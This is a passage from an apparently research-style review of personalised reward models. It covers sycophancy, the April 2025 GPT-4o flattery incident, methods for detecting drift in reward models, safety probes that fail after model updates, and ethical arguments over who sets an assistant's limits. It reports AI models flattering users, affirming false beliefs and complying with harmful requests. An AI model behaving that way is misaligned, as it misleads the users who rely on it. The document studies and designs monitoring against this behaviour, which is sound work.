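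Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested something closer to the training mechanism, using automated judges. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that they expected to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. For each value, they trained two copies of Llama 3.2 3B, one with a judge that rewarded the value and one with a judge that rewarded its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models rewarded for the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of cases, compared with 36.9 percent for those rewarded for the opposites. The largest difference, 6 points, was for supportiveness. For 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. A user who rewards support could push a model in a similar way, but these judges applied written rules and did not learn from anyone's choices.

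In the experiment described earlier, Williams and colleagues used ratings from simulated users to train a single chatbot for all of them. No published study seems to have fitted reward models to individual users and then tested those models for unwarranted agreement. Shapira and colleagues' method would suit such a test because it needs only a user's reward model, the population model, and a set of answers that agree with or correct the user, to be scored by both models.

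### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how user feedback helped make a widely used assistant sycophantic. On 25 April 2025, the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

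A small change in weights can make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one. Suppose the primary signal scores the honest answer 1 point above the flattering one, and user ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the ratings have 20 percent of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. At 40 percent, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points.

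The update also changed how the model used memory. OpenAI reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but says it had no evidence of a broad increase.

OpenAI's checks before launch missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users in a trial liked the new model. None of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy, although the company's published guidelines discourage it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when test results are good.

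OpenAI made this change to a shared model, so it is evidence about the danger of the feedback signal, not about per-user adapters. An adapter trained on one person's thumbs-up ratings would use the same kind of signal, though, and with less scrutiny. OpenAI could notice the problem in two days because all its users had the same model. If a million adapters each changed a little at different times, there would be no single launch to review or version to restore.

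### Adapting the tone but not the substance

An assistant can adapt its tone to a user without agreeing with them. Suppose a user promised to help a friend move house, cancelled that morning because she was tired, and asks whether she was wrong. If she is anxious, the assistant might first acknowledge that she was exhausted and that the friendship can recover, then explain that cancelling so late was unfair and offer to help draft an apology. If she likes directness, it could say in two sentences that cancelling was unfair and that she should apologise today and offer to help unpack. The judgement and advice are the same in both cases, whereas a sycophantic answer would tell her that she was right to put her rest first.

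Facts about the user can still change the substance of the answer. If she had cancelled because of a fever, the judgement should be different, but her wish to hear that she was right should not change it.

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found that personalisation can affect the tone and substance of an answer differently. They gave nine models the same questions with and without a randomly chosen user profile, and an automated judge compared the two answers. For personal advice, the personalised answer was more emotionally validating in 66 percent of comparisons and more hedged in 70 percent, but more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 27 percent. Personalisation therefore usually made the models question that framing more. When the models judged who was at fault in a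 dispute, a profile made them warmer without changing how they assigned blame.

Personalisation had no systematic effect on factual questions, but in debates the personalised answer was more open to the user's position in 70 percent of comparisons. A profile alone did not make a model more likely to abandon its position over ten rounds of argument, but rebuttals based on invented personal experience did. The profiles were random, so they did not reveal the user's actual beliefs, and real profiles may give a model more to agree with.

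In a reward model, the same separation would mean letting each user set their own weights on tone while all users share one weight on agreement. If the developer had fixed Nadia's weight on agreement at zero, the adapter would have attributed all of the extra 1.2 to correctness. Her model would then have scored a correction of her false belief 2.2 points above an answer that agreed with it.

Tone and agreement may be hard to separate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier research in which training models to be warmer made them less accurate and more sycophantic. Instructions alone may not prevent sycophancy. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini first consider whether it needed the user's profile and memories, its resistance score rose from 20 to 48, still far below the 99.5 it had with no personal context. Kelley and Riedl point out that a warm, heavily hedged answer can sound like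 agreement even when a careful reading shows that it isn't, so users may miss the difference.

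## How divergence from the population model is detected

A developer can compare a user's reward model with the population model by their weights, their scores, their rankings of answers, or the output of a policy trained to optimise each one. Comparing weights takes the fewest resources and comparing policy outputs takes the most, but the outputs are what the user sees. A developer cannot tell from any of these comparisons why two models differ.

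### Distance between weights

When users' reward models share a basis, the system already stores each user's weights, so measuring their distance from the population's weights takes almost no computation. But this distance can be badly misleading. Multiplying a reward function by ten moves it far from the original without changing any of its rankings. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that two reward functions with very small values can be very close together and still rank every pair in opposite order.

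The angle between two models' weights is unaffected by scale, but it doesn't account for correlations between features. Suppose one feature counts the warnings in an answer and another counts the words in those warnings. One model puts all its weight on the first feature and another puts all its weight on the second. The cosine between their weights is zero, but the models rank most answers alike because answers with more warnings usually devote more words to them. If the two features have a correlation of 0.63, the models' scores also have a correlation of 0.63.

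Eldagla and colleagues found that two nearly orthogonal scoring directions can still produce correlated scores. They compared the population direction learned from PRISM with the scoring direction of the pretrained reward model that supplied the embeddings. The cosine between the two directions was 0.012, no larger than is typical for random directions in 4,096 dimensions, but the correlation between their scores was 0.63. On Community Alignment, the cosine was 0.055 and the correlation was 0.75.

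Some distance also comes from the choice of training data. When researchers refitted the population direction on different splits of the same data, the resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.86, even though the population's preferences had not changed.

Weights are also a poor guide to what a difference is about. Researchers often compare a direction with others that represent named concepts, such as confidence or formatting, which they derive from example texts written by a language model. When Eldagla and colleagues gave two language models the same instructions for writing these texts, the resulting directions for the same concept had an average cosine of only 0.67, and the cosine for repetition was −0.25.

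### What the shape of an adapter can reveal

Adapters that change the network itself contain far more numbers than a list of ten weights, and their structure may hold traces of how they were trained. Paul (2026) tested this with 38 LoRA adapters for a small Llama model in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*. Ten healthy adapters were trained to imitate preferred answers. Another fourteen were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Paul reversed the labels in these comparisons, so eight of the fourteen were trained to prefer harmful answers and six to prefer unhelpful ones. Ten more were made by steering, which inserts a chosen direction into the weights without training, and four were left over from a pilot.

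Paul summarised each adapter by the size of its weight changes, how evenly they were spread across directions, and how closely those directions matched the healthy adapters'. A simple classifier then separated drifted adapters from healthy ones perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random drifted adapter above a random healthy one, so guessing would give 0.5. The classifier also separated the two kinds of reversed DPO adapter perfectly.

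In the pilot, an adapter's size mainly reflected how long it had been trained, and size alone was not enough to identify what it had been trained to do. A developer who monitors only the size of a user's adapter therefore can't distinguish a strong preference for short answers from a weakened safeguard.

The perfect scores come from very small tests, with 11 adapters in the first and five in the second. The first test is also confounded, because all the healthy adapters learned by imitation and most of the drifted ones by DPO. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise the training method. Its failure on other methods fits this explanation. A classifier trained on the DPO adapters scored every steered adapter as healthier than every DPO one, which gave an AUC of 0.00. However, the steered adapters produced incoherent text, so they are weak evidence about methods that work properly.

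The classifier's drift score is also only a coarse guide to behaviour. Adapters trained to prefer harmful answers complied with 26.6 percent of harmful requests, compared with 11.2 percent for the healthy ones. Across 24 adapters, the drift score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance. But nearly all the scores were close to zero or one, so the correlation mainly reflects which side of the boundary an adapter was on. The adapters trained to be unhelpful also scored near one, although they complied with only 15.3 percent of harmful requests.

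Among the adapters trained to prefer harmful answers, the size of the weight change predicted compliance almost perfectly. Size may therefore indicate how severe a change is once a developer knows what kind of change it is. All these results come from one base model and deliberately damaged adapters, so a reward adapter fitted to someone's ordinary choices may not show such a clear pattern.

### Correlation of scores on the same prompts

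A more direct test is to score the same answers to the same prompts with both models and correlate the scores. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) similarly compares public reward models by the rank correlation of their scores for possible answers to a single prompt. With many prompts, the developer must first centre the scores by subtracting each model's average score for a prompt from its scores for that prompt's answers.

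Scores must be centred within each prompt because Bradley–Terry training is unaffected by any constant that a model adds to all its scores for one prompt. Suppose the population model scores two answers about a recipe 10 and 11, and two answers about a medicine 0 and 1. A user's model scores the recipe answers 11 and 10, and the medicine answers 1 and 0. The user's model reverses both rankings, but the correlation across the four scores is 0.98 because both models score the recipe answers about ten points higher. After centring, the correlation is −1.

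These offsets are large in practice. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how much of the variance in scores lay between prompts. The share was 34 to 64 percent in six public reward models and about zero in human ratings of the same answers. If two models have identical offsets that account for 64 percent of their variance, but rank the answers to every prompt in exactly opposite ways, their uncentred correlation is still 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28.

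Centring removes information that matters for other purposes. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used reward models to choose training examples from many prompts at once, centring made the selection worse for all six models. A difference in offsets can therefore affect how a developer filters data, even though it doesn't affect which answer to a given prompt scores highest.

The correlation ρ can be turned into a distance, called the Pearson distance:

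D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 when the centred scores agree perfectly up to scale, about 0.71 when they are unrelated, and 1 when they are exactly opposed. For ρ = 0.68, it is √(0.32 / 2) = √0.16 = 0.40.

A single distance does not show the direction of a difference. In the earlier example, an average user had weights of 0.85 on brevity and 0 on caution, while Maya's weight on caution was 2.2 and Tom's was −2.2. If the two features vary independently and by the same amount, each of their models has a correlation of 0.36 with the population model and a distance of 0.57 from it. But Maya's model favours more warnings than the population model does, and Tom's favours fewer.

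An average over many prompts can also hide a serious change on a few. Suppose one test prompt in a hundred concerns safety, and a user's model matches the population model on the other 99 but reverses every ranking on the safety prompt. If scores vary equally on all prompts, the correlation is still 0.98 and the distance is only 0.10.

### EPIC and STARC

The Pearson distance is part of Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a method that Gleave, Dennis and colleagues developed for systems that act step by step (*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, 2020). EPIC removes differences between reward functions that do not affect the best course of action, then measures the differences that remain.

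The main such difference is potential shaping, which gives an agent a bonus for entering a state and takes it back when the agent leaves. If Φ(s) is the bonus for state s and γ is the discount on future rewards, shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a long run, the bonuses cancel out except for a term that depends only on the starting state, which the agent can't change.

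EPIC removes shaping by replacing each reward with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters inside the average E stand for randomly drawn states and actions. The method then calculates the Pearson distance between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution.

When an assistant answers a single prompt, the prompt is the state, the answer is the action, and nothing follows, so γ is zero. EPIC's formula then becomes R(s, a, s′) − E[R(s, A, S′)], the reward for an answer minus the average reward for answers to that prompt. Centring rewards within each prompt is therefore the one-step form of EPIC. The full formula matters when each reply affects what the user says next.

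Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret, which here means the reward lost by optimising one function when the other is correct. The limit is

16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the size of the correct reward function. K has to be large enough that K times the coverage probability of every transition is at least its probability under either optimised policy. Suppose an unusual answer makes up 0.1 percent of the test set, but an optimised policy gives it half the time. K must then be at least 500, and the guarantee is practically worthless. The test set should therefore include answers written by optimised policies as well as by the original language model.

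STARC (standardised reward comparison) puts each reward function into a standard form, divides it by its size, and measures the distance between the results. The standard form removes potential shaping. It also removes differences in how reward is spread across an action's possible outcomes when the average is the same, which EPIC leaves in. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for either outcome, while the other gives 2 for the first and 0 for the second. The action is worth 1 on average under both, so every policy earns the same on average, but the EPIC distance between them can still be above zero.

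A STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that it gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, relative to the range of reward that policies can achieve. A small distance therefore guarantees a small worst-case loss, while a large one means that optimising the wrong function could cause a substantial loss. They also show that EPIC gives neither bound when regret is measured this way. In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

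Sample-based estimates of these distances can be too high. In a simulated robot arm, two equivalent reward functions had an estimated STARC distance of 0.90, although the true distance was zero. Two opposite reward functions had an estimated distance of 1.71, on a scale that ends at 2. The estimates ranked the two pairs correctly, but an estimate of 0.90 would be hard to interpret without a comparison pair whose true distance is known.

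The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends such distances particularly when the true reward is known. A real user's true reward function is unknown, so in personalisation these distances measure how two fitted models differ, not how far either is from that function.

These distances also ignore scale, which is a drawback here. In the first section's example, seventy users had a reward gap of 2.2 between answers A and B, while the population model had a gap of 0.66. Both rank A first, so the distance on this pair is zero. Yet with β = 1, a policy trained on the users' own rewards gives A 90 percent of the time, while one trained on the population model gives it 66 percent. Developers should therefore also compare the spread of the centred scores.

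### Share of reversed rankings

The share of answer pairs that two models rank in opposite order is easier to interpret than a correlation. If centred scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.68 means the models order about 26 percent of pairs differently. A developer can also read those pairs to see whether they concern, for example, formatting or medical warnings.

Some reversals occur without any difference in preferences. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained a reward model with the same settings, the new version ranked 15 to 19 percent of pairs differently from the old one. Retraining could therefore account for part of a 26 percent reversal rate if a developer retrained the shared network between two checks, but not if the network stayed the same and only ten user weights changed.

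This measure's main weakness is that it weights every reversal equally. Swapping two equally good recipes counts as much as preferring burglary instructions to a refusal. It also doesn't show when a reversal is close. Lena's fondness for detail turned a refusal's lead of 2 points into a deficit of 0.4, but if the lead had fallen only to 0.1, the count would not have changed. On safety prompts, a developer should also track the size of the lead.

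### Change in behaviour after optimisation

The most realistic test is to optimise the user's model and the population model in the same way, then compare the answers. This can reveal the amplification described in the previous section, which score comparisons miss.

The result of testing a reward model through a policy's behaviour depends on which answers the policy can produce. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who ranks three outcomes A, B, C and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. As long as A is available, the system chooses it and the error has no visible effect. If A becomes unavailable, the system chooses C, the user's least favourite. For a personalised assistant, a new language model that writes different answers could expose an old error in the same way. Poor optimisation can also make a good reward model look bad.

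Quite different reward models can produce similar behaviour. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), eight strong reward models scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on the benchmark. Policies trained on them with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, scored between 59.5 and 60.7 on other tasks. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy.

Tests built for personalisation are not clearly better at predicting behaviour. Ma and colleagues ranked reward models on a test based on PRISM and found that the rankings had a correlation of only 0.09 with the quality of the answers the models selected and 0.14 with the quality of the policies they trained, though the study compared only six reward models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points to one possible reason, which is that benchmarks usually contain answers from sources other than the policy being trained,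 while optimisation applies the reward model to the policy's own answers.

Optimising a policy for every user takes a lot of compute, but a developer can test a small fixed set of prompts at each update. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) uses such a set to measure, at each checkpoint, how far an adapting model's predictions have moved, how uncertain they are, and how large the margin between options is. The aim is to detect a loss of general ability that improving scores on the current task would hide.

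### How many comparisons a monitor needs

A developer can precisely measure how far a user's reward model diverges from the population model by comparing the two on a fixed set of prompts, without any input from the user. It is much harder to find out whether the user's model still matches what she wants, because the developer needs her choices to check this.

Suppose a model's pair accuracy for one user falls from 65 percent to 55 percent. A standard test at the 5 percent level, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall, needs about this many comparisons in each period:

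n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.10² ≈ 370

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. The products in the second bracket measure how much accuracy varies randomly in each period. PRISM has a median of 15 held-out pairs per user and a maximum of 32.

| Fall in pair accuracy | Comparisons needed in each period |
|---|---|
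| 65% to 60% | About 1,470 |
| 65% to 55% | About 370 |
| 65% to 45% | About 93 |
| 65% to 25% | About 20 |

With 15 comparisons in each period, the test has only about a 9 percent chance of detecting a fall from 65 to 55 percent. A service that ran it on a million users every month would also get about 50,000 false alarms each time if nothing had changed.

Pooling data across users helps a developer notice a general problem. Twenty-five users with 15 comparisons each provide about 370, and PRISM's 1,029 users have 15,754 held-out pairs. The PRISM pairs would be enough to detect a fall of about 1.5 points across the population, but they wouldn't show which users were responsible.

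For a single user, testing two models on the same choices is more efficient than testing them on separate ones. If the user's current and earlier models disagree on 20 percent of pairs, detecting a ten-point difference in their accuracy takes about 150 comparisons instead of 370. Even 150 is ten times the number PRISM provides per user.

Prediction errors are also least informative for the users who are hardest to model. *PEARL* (2026), a method that adapts when some of a user's preferences change, detects these changes by a sudden rise in errors. After an artificial flip in preferences, it outperformed a simpler method by 3.9 points for users whom the model had predicted well, but had almost no advantage for those it had predicted badly. The flip barely changed the second group's errors because they were already high. If the pull toward the population has made Tom's model inaccurate, a real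 change in his wishes may therefore go undetected.

High prediction error doesn't establish that a user's preferences have changed. *SPRInG* (2026), which selects interactions for updating a user's adapter, found that many of the interactions the current adapter predicted worst were of low quality. It instead looks for interactions that are both new and of good quality.

### Safety probes that go out of date

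A developer may also monitor safety with a probe, a simple classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to flag dangerous requests. The probe depends on the model, so it can stop working properly when the model changes.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, then left them unchanged while replacing the language model with a later version. Across 18 tests on public models, the false alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent.

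The probes could still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Their AUC, which measures how reliably they score harmful prompts higher, changed by less than 0.006 in every case. But the scores had shifted relative to the fixed threshold. If scores for harmless prompts follow a bell curve, raising them all by 1.3 standard deviations increases the share above the threshold from 1 percent to about 15 percent without changing their order.

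The one case in the other direction is more worrying. After an update to the next version of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probe raised very few false alarms but caught only 37 percent of harmful prompts, down from 74 percent. A developer who watched only for complaints about unnecessary refusals might have mistaken this for an improvement.

In all nine tests in the first phase of Shire and Kim's study, resetting the threshold on a stored set of harmless prompts returned the false alarm rate to its target without new labels. A developer should reset the threshold whenever the shared network changes. Adapters that alter the network for each user may each need their own threshold, although Shire and Kim did not test personalised models. Adapters that only reweight a fixed set of scores do not change the probe's input.

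Reward thresholds have a similar problem when the prompts change. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a cut-off that kept 30 percent of the answers in one dataset. In a related dataset, the same cut-off kept 46 to 60 percent for five of the six reward models.

### A monitoring procedure

The procedure below is a synthesis of these findings. Its parts have some support, but no published study appears to have tested the whole.

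1. Give every user's model the same fixed set of safety prompts, with safe and unsafe answers to each, and score them after every update. Add answers that the personalised system itself writes, because these are what optimisation will select from. If the system behaves safely on 300 randomly chosen prompts of one kind, its failure rate on that kind is probably below 1 percent. A rarer failure needs a larger test.

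2. Set separate thresholds for taste and safety. *DriftGuard* (2026), a monitor for toxic comments, does something similar, with a threshold of 0.30 for overall drift and 0.005 for the rate of attacks on people's identity. In one test, overall drift was only 0.0775, so the general alarm stayed silent. For a reward model, a single reversal on a safety prompt could trigger a review, as could a large fall in the safe answer's lead. Differences in taste need a much looser threshold, or the monitor will mostly flag people with unusual tastes.

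3. Compare the user's model with her own earlier model as well as with the population's. For taste, the change since the last check is more informative than the distance from other people. The developer has to keep earlier versions of the adapter and score both versions with the same shared network. Otherwise an update to the network could look like a change in the user.

4. Ask the user about large or uncertain changes. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a drift detector for AI agents, asks users to label the alerts it is least sure about, and estimates that this would reduce their work about tenfold, though only on theoretical grounds. For a reward model, a useful question would describe a concrete change, such as "Your answers now include fewer warnings about side effects. Do you want that?" A general question about satisfaction would reveal much less.

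The third step matters because distance from the population can shrink for a bad reason. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that Maya starts choosing the cautious answer seven times in ten instead of nine, and her weight on caution falls from 2.2 to 0.85. The table uses the same assumptions about the two features as before.

| Model | Distance from the population | Distance from the user's earlier model |
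|---|---|---|
| Tom, whose preferences have not changed | 0.57 | 0 |
| Maya, after training as a nurse | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Maya, after a month of blunt answers | 0.38 | 0.21 |

Maya's distance from the population was 0.57 before the change, so a monitor that tracked only this distance would count both versions of her story as an improvement. Comparing her model with its earlier version shows that it changed, but not why.

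Tom's model is further from the population model and completely stable. He may hold a considered minority view, or his adapter may have learned a mistake before the developer saved the first version. A legitimate minority view and drift can produce the same scores, so detection alone cannot distinguish them. Asking the user provides more evidence, but it isn't conclusive because the system may also have influenced the user's answer.

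## Who should decide when personal and population judgements conflict

A monitor can show that a user's reward model ranks answers differently from the population model, but someone has to decide which ranking the system should follow. It could be the user, the public through some collective procedure, or a fixed rule that binds everyone. It could also be the user's own considered judgement, which may differ from what she wants right now. Each option sounds reasonable in general, and four cases help to test them:

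- **Tone:** Ines wants dry, sarcastic answers, although most people prefer friendly ones.
- **Warnings:** Tom, from the earlier examples, wants no health warnings, even when he asks about medicine.
- **False claim:** Nadia believes that antibiotics cure colds and wants the assistant to confirm it.
- **Neighbour:** Greg wants help writing a post that humiliates the man next door.

In each case the population model ranks the answers differently from the user, and an adapter could learn to reverse that ranking. The cases differ in who is affected. Only Ines reads the sarcasm. Tom bears most of the risk of a missing warning, unless he is asking about medicine for his child. Nadia may take a useless drug, and needless antibiotics also help resistant bacteria to spread, which harms strangers. Nearly all the harm from Greg's post falls on his neighbour, and a reward model fitted to Greg's choices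 contains no information about what the neighbour wants.

### The individual decides

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that pooling preferences imposes the majority's taste on everyone else, as in the first section's example of seventy and thirty users. The more preferences are pooled, the more people are in the minority on at least one. If 30 percent of people are in the minority on each of three unrelated preferences, such as formality, detail and style, only 34 percent (0.7³) are in the majority on all three.

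Gârbacea also appeals to autonomy. People should be able to define their own values, and most current preference data come from English-speaking, Western and educated annotators. Personalisation would then be a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. This is plausible for Ines if the adapter works, but tests on real people's choices between texts give little reason to assume it does. The claim is false in Greg's case because his neighbour loses.

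The most serious objection is that a system could use its knowledge of a user's biases and emotional weak points to manipulate her, either by persuading her or by shifting her preferences toward whatever is commercially or politically useful. Gârbacea acknowledges this risk but replies that a system built for the majority also manipulates people, by making them more alike. The paper cites an experiment in which prolonged use of language models led to a nearly 70 percent increase in essays that stayed neutral on a contested question.

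The reply shows that a shared model isn't neutral, but not that the two kinds of influence are equally dangerous. A shared model gives everyone similar answers, so outsiders can examine them and measure their slant. A personalised system can exploit each user's particular weakness in conversations that nobody else sees. Because adapters are added to a shared model, a personalised system can also have the shared model's slant.

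Gârbacea's remedy is to let users see, correct and delete what the system has learned about them, reset their profile, and state preferences that override the inferred ones. These controls would help Tom if his adapter was wrong about his preferences. They would help less for someone whose preferences the system has already changed, because she may see nothing to correct.

Another objection is that nobody can audit a million different assistants. Gârbacea answers with "bounded personalization", which lets users choose style, tone and level of detail, requires safeguards on value-laden topics, and keeps three things the same for everyone:

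- factual accuracy
- safety-critical information
- protection against content that harms third parties

The paper therefore supports Ines's position but opposes Nadia's and Greg's. It also opposes Tom's whenever a warning is safety-critical. That is harder to justify under Gârbacea's own test, which is whether a behaviour affects other people, because an adult who skips a warning about his own medicine mainly endangers himself. A more consistent individualist would let Tom decide and accept that he may be hurt.

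Gârbacea says the authority to set these limits should come from open deliberation and processes that people can contest. Even this defence of individual choice therefore relies on a collective procedure to decide how far that choice extends.

### A collective procedure decides

A few people inside companies make most of the decisions that shape an AI system. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that everyone the system affects should have a say in whether to build it, which data to use, how to label them, which type of model to choose and what to train it for. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine conflicting preferences, would supply criteria for judging the procedures used to make these decisions.

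The main attraction of this approach is that it counts people who never use the system. A public procedure can include Greg's neighbour, whom Greg's comparisons leave out. Most people are not experts in machine learning, so Bachmann and colleagues suggest deliberation with expert advice, or representation by advocacy groups and regulators. The public could also decide which matters to leave to individuals instead of voting on every answer, and would presumably leave tone to Ines.

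A population model is a poor substitute for such a procedure. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) describe a "tyranny of the crowdworker". They cite one project in which five contractors supplied half the data and another in which about 20 workers supplied 80 percent. Those workers were paid to judge answers and had no mandate to set rules for millions of users.

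The result can also depend on how a language model happens to word its answers. Halpern and colleagues explain that Bradley–Terry training is sensitive to near-duplicates because, in the ideal case, it ranks answers by their Borda score, the chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer an answer that gives a dose with a warning (A) and 40 percent prefer one that gives the dose alone (B), so A wins. If the language model then adds a clumsy paraphrase of B, which everyone ranks just below B, B wins instead, because it beats the other two answers 70 percent of the time on average, compared with 60 percent for A.

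| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats the paraphrase | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: dose with a warning | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B: dose alone | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| Paraphrase of B | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about warnings.

A properly designed procedure could avoid this flaw, but someone would still have to decide how much weight each group gets, such as whether pharmacists should count for more than other people on dose warnings. Bachmann and colleagues want the public to settle such questions too, for example through a deliberative council. Someone then has to choose the council's members, so the process eventually has to rest on an institution that people already accept. The paper offers a way to compare procedures but does not propose or test a particular one.

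A fair procedure can also reach an unjust result. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, observes that a discriminatory policy can be popular but unjust, and concludes that preferences are evidence about what is right but not the final standard. If Greg's neighbour belongs to a group that most voters despise, the neighbour's own vote may not protect him.

### Sen's conflict between unanimity and a personal sphere

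One way to protect individuals from the majority is to give each person a private sphere that the collective can't touch. The economist Amartya Sen proved in "The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal" (1970) that this can conflict even with unanimous preferences. He considered rules that turn people's individual rankings of outcomes into a collective ranking, and asked for three properties:

- The rule works for any set of individual rankings.
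- If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the collective ranking does too.
- At least two people each have a personal sphere, which is at least one pair of outcomes that the collective ranks exactly as that person does.

Sen proved that any rule with all three properties sometimes produces a cycle, in which every outcome has another ranked above it.

His example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious at the time for its sex scenes, and two people, whom later writers named Prude and Lewd. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

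| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude disapproves of the book but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would enjoy reading it but would rather make Prude read it.

If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, only Prude's own reading is at stake, so his preference decides and "nobody" ranks above "Prude". If the choice is between Lewd and nobody, Lewd's preference decides for the same reason, and "Lewd" ranks above "nobody". Both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so unanimity ranks "Prude" above "Lewd". The three rankings form a cycle, with Prude above Lewd, Lewd above nobody and nobody above Prude.

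With per-user adapters, people no longer need to share one copy of a model, but their preferences can still conflict. Suppose Maya and Tom each control their own health warnings. Maya keeps hers and Tom turns his off. However, Maya worries about Tom so much that she would give up her own warnings if he kept his. Tom finds Maya overanxious and would put up with warnings if she went without. Both would prefer to swap settings, so letting each person decide has led to an outcome they both like less.

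A service therefore can't guarantee both that it will respect private settings and that it will follow every unanimous preference. Borda scoring always respects unanimity and never produces a cycle, so a developer who used it to rank complete arrangements of who gets which settings would have to override someone's personal sphere in some cases.

Personalisation is still possible under the theorem. The conflict arises only because Maya and Tom care about each other's settings. If each cared only about the answers they receive, letting them choose their own settings would cause no such problem. Many people do care what an assistant tells others, especially in response to dangerous requests, so the conflict matters in practice. But a developer could reasonably ignore Maya's wishes about Tom's private settings, or Tom's about hers, and the theorem doesn't show whether that is right.

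It also leaves open what belongs in the personal sphere. Greg's post is about someone else, so he can't claim it is purely private. Nadia's case is different because whether antibiotics cure colds doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

### A fixed floor binds everyone

If both individuals and majorities can choose badly, some standards could bind everyone, whatever they prefer. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose that an AI system should pursue competence within three constraints: factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. The system may not violate these constraints to give a more useful or popular answer, and it should refuse if no helpful answer satisfies all three.

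Their first argument is that people say they want accurate and honest AI but reward answers that flatter them. Their second is that many widely held values are harmful. They cite a UNICEF estimate that about 30 percent of adults worldwide consider physical punishment necessary for raising a child properly, and a survey in which 54 percent of people in Lebanon had used personal connections to get public services. A system that reproduced local norms would help people continue such practices.

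Above the floor, Kazeev and Phan let language, formality and other matters of presentation follow the user, which settles Ines's case in her favour. They also let recommendations vary where reasonable values differ. For example, career advice for someone with strong family obligations should take them into account.

Critics may object that this floor expresses one culture's values. Kazeev and Phan grant that their argument comes from a particular tradition, but reply that each standard can be judged by something other than people's preferences. A claim is accurate if it matches reality, advice is competent if it works, and a statement is honest if it matches what the model represents as true. They define lawfulness by how predictably and impartially rules apply.

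These benchmarks make the floor easier to check, but they don't justify imposing it on someone who would rather do without it. Kazeev and Phan justify it by arguing that people need accurate information and predictable rules to achieve almost any goal. This gives Nadia a strong reason to want the truth about antibiotics, since she presumably wants to recover from her cold. The argument is less persuasive for someone who only wants reassurance about something she can't change.

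On their view, the assistant may not confirm Nadia's claim, but it can still choose its framing, its emphasis and what to explain first, as a tactful doctor would.

Tom's case is harder. Kazeev and Phan's definition of honesty excludes answers that are strategically incomplete to win approval. Leaving out a dangerous drug interaction to please Tom could be dishonest by this definition, but he knows he asked for no warnings, so he is less likely to be misled. For the related problem of laws that require a system to omit information, they recommend omitting as little as the law allows and disclosing the omission. Extending this recommendation to Tom would mean dropping routine warnings, telling him so, and keeping any warning whose omission would mislead him.

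The floor also leaves a gap in Greg's case, because a humiliating post can be accurate, honest and legal. The three constraints exclude false accusations and unlawful harassment, but not ordinary cruelty. Kazeev and Phan say separate safety limits on lawful but harmful answers should remain in place. Those limits aren't part of the floor, so someone else has to define them.

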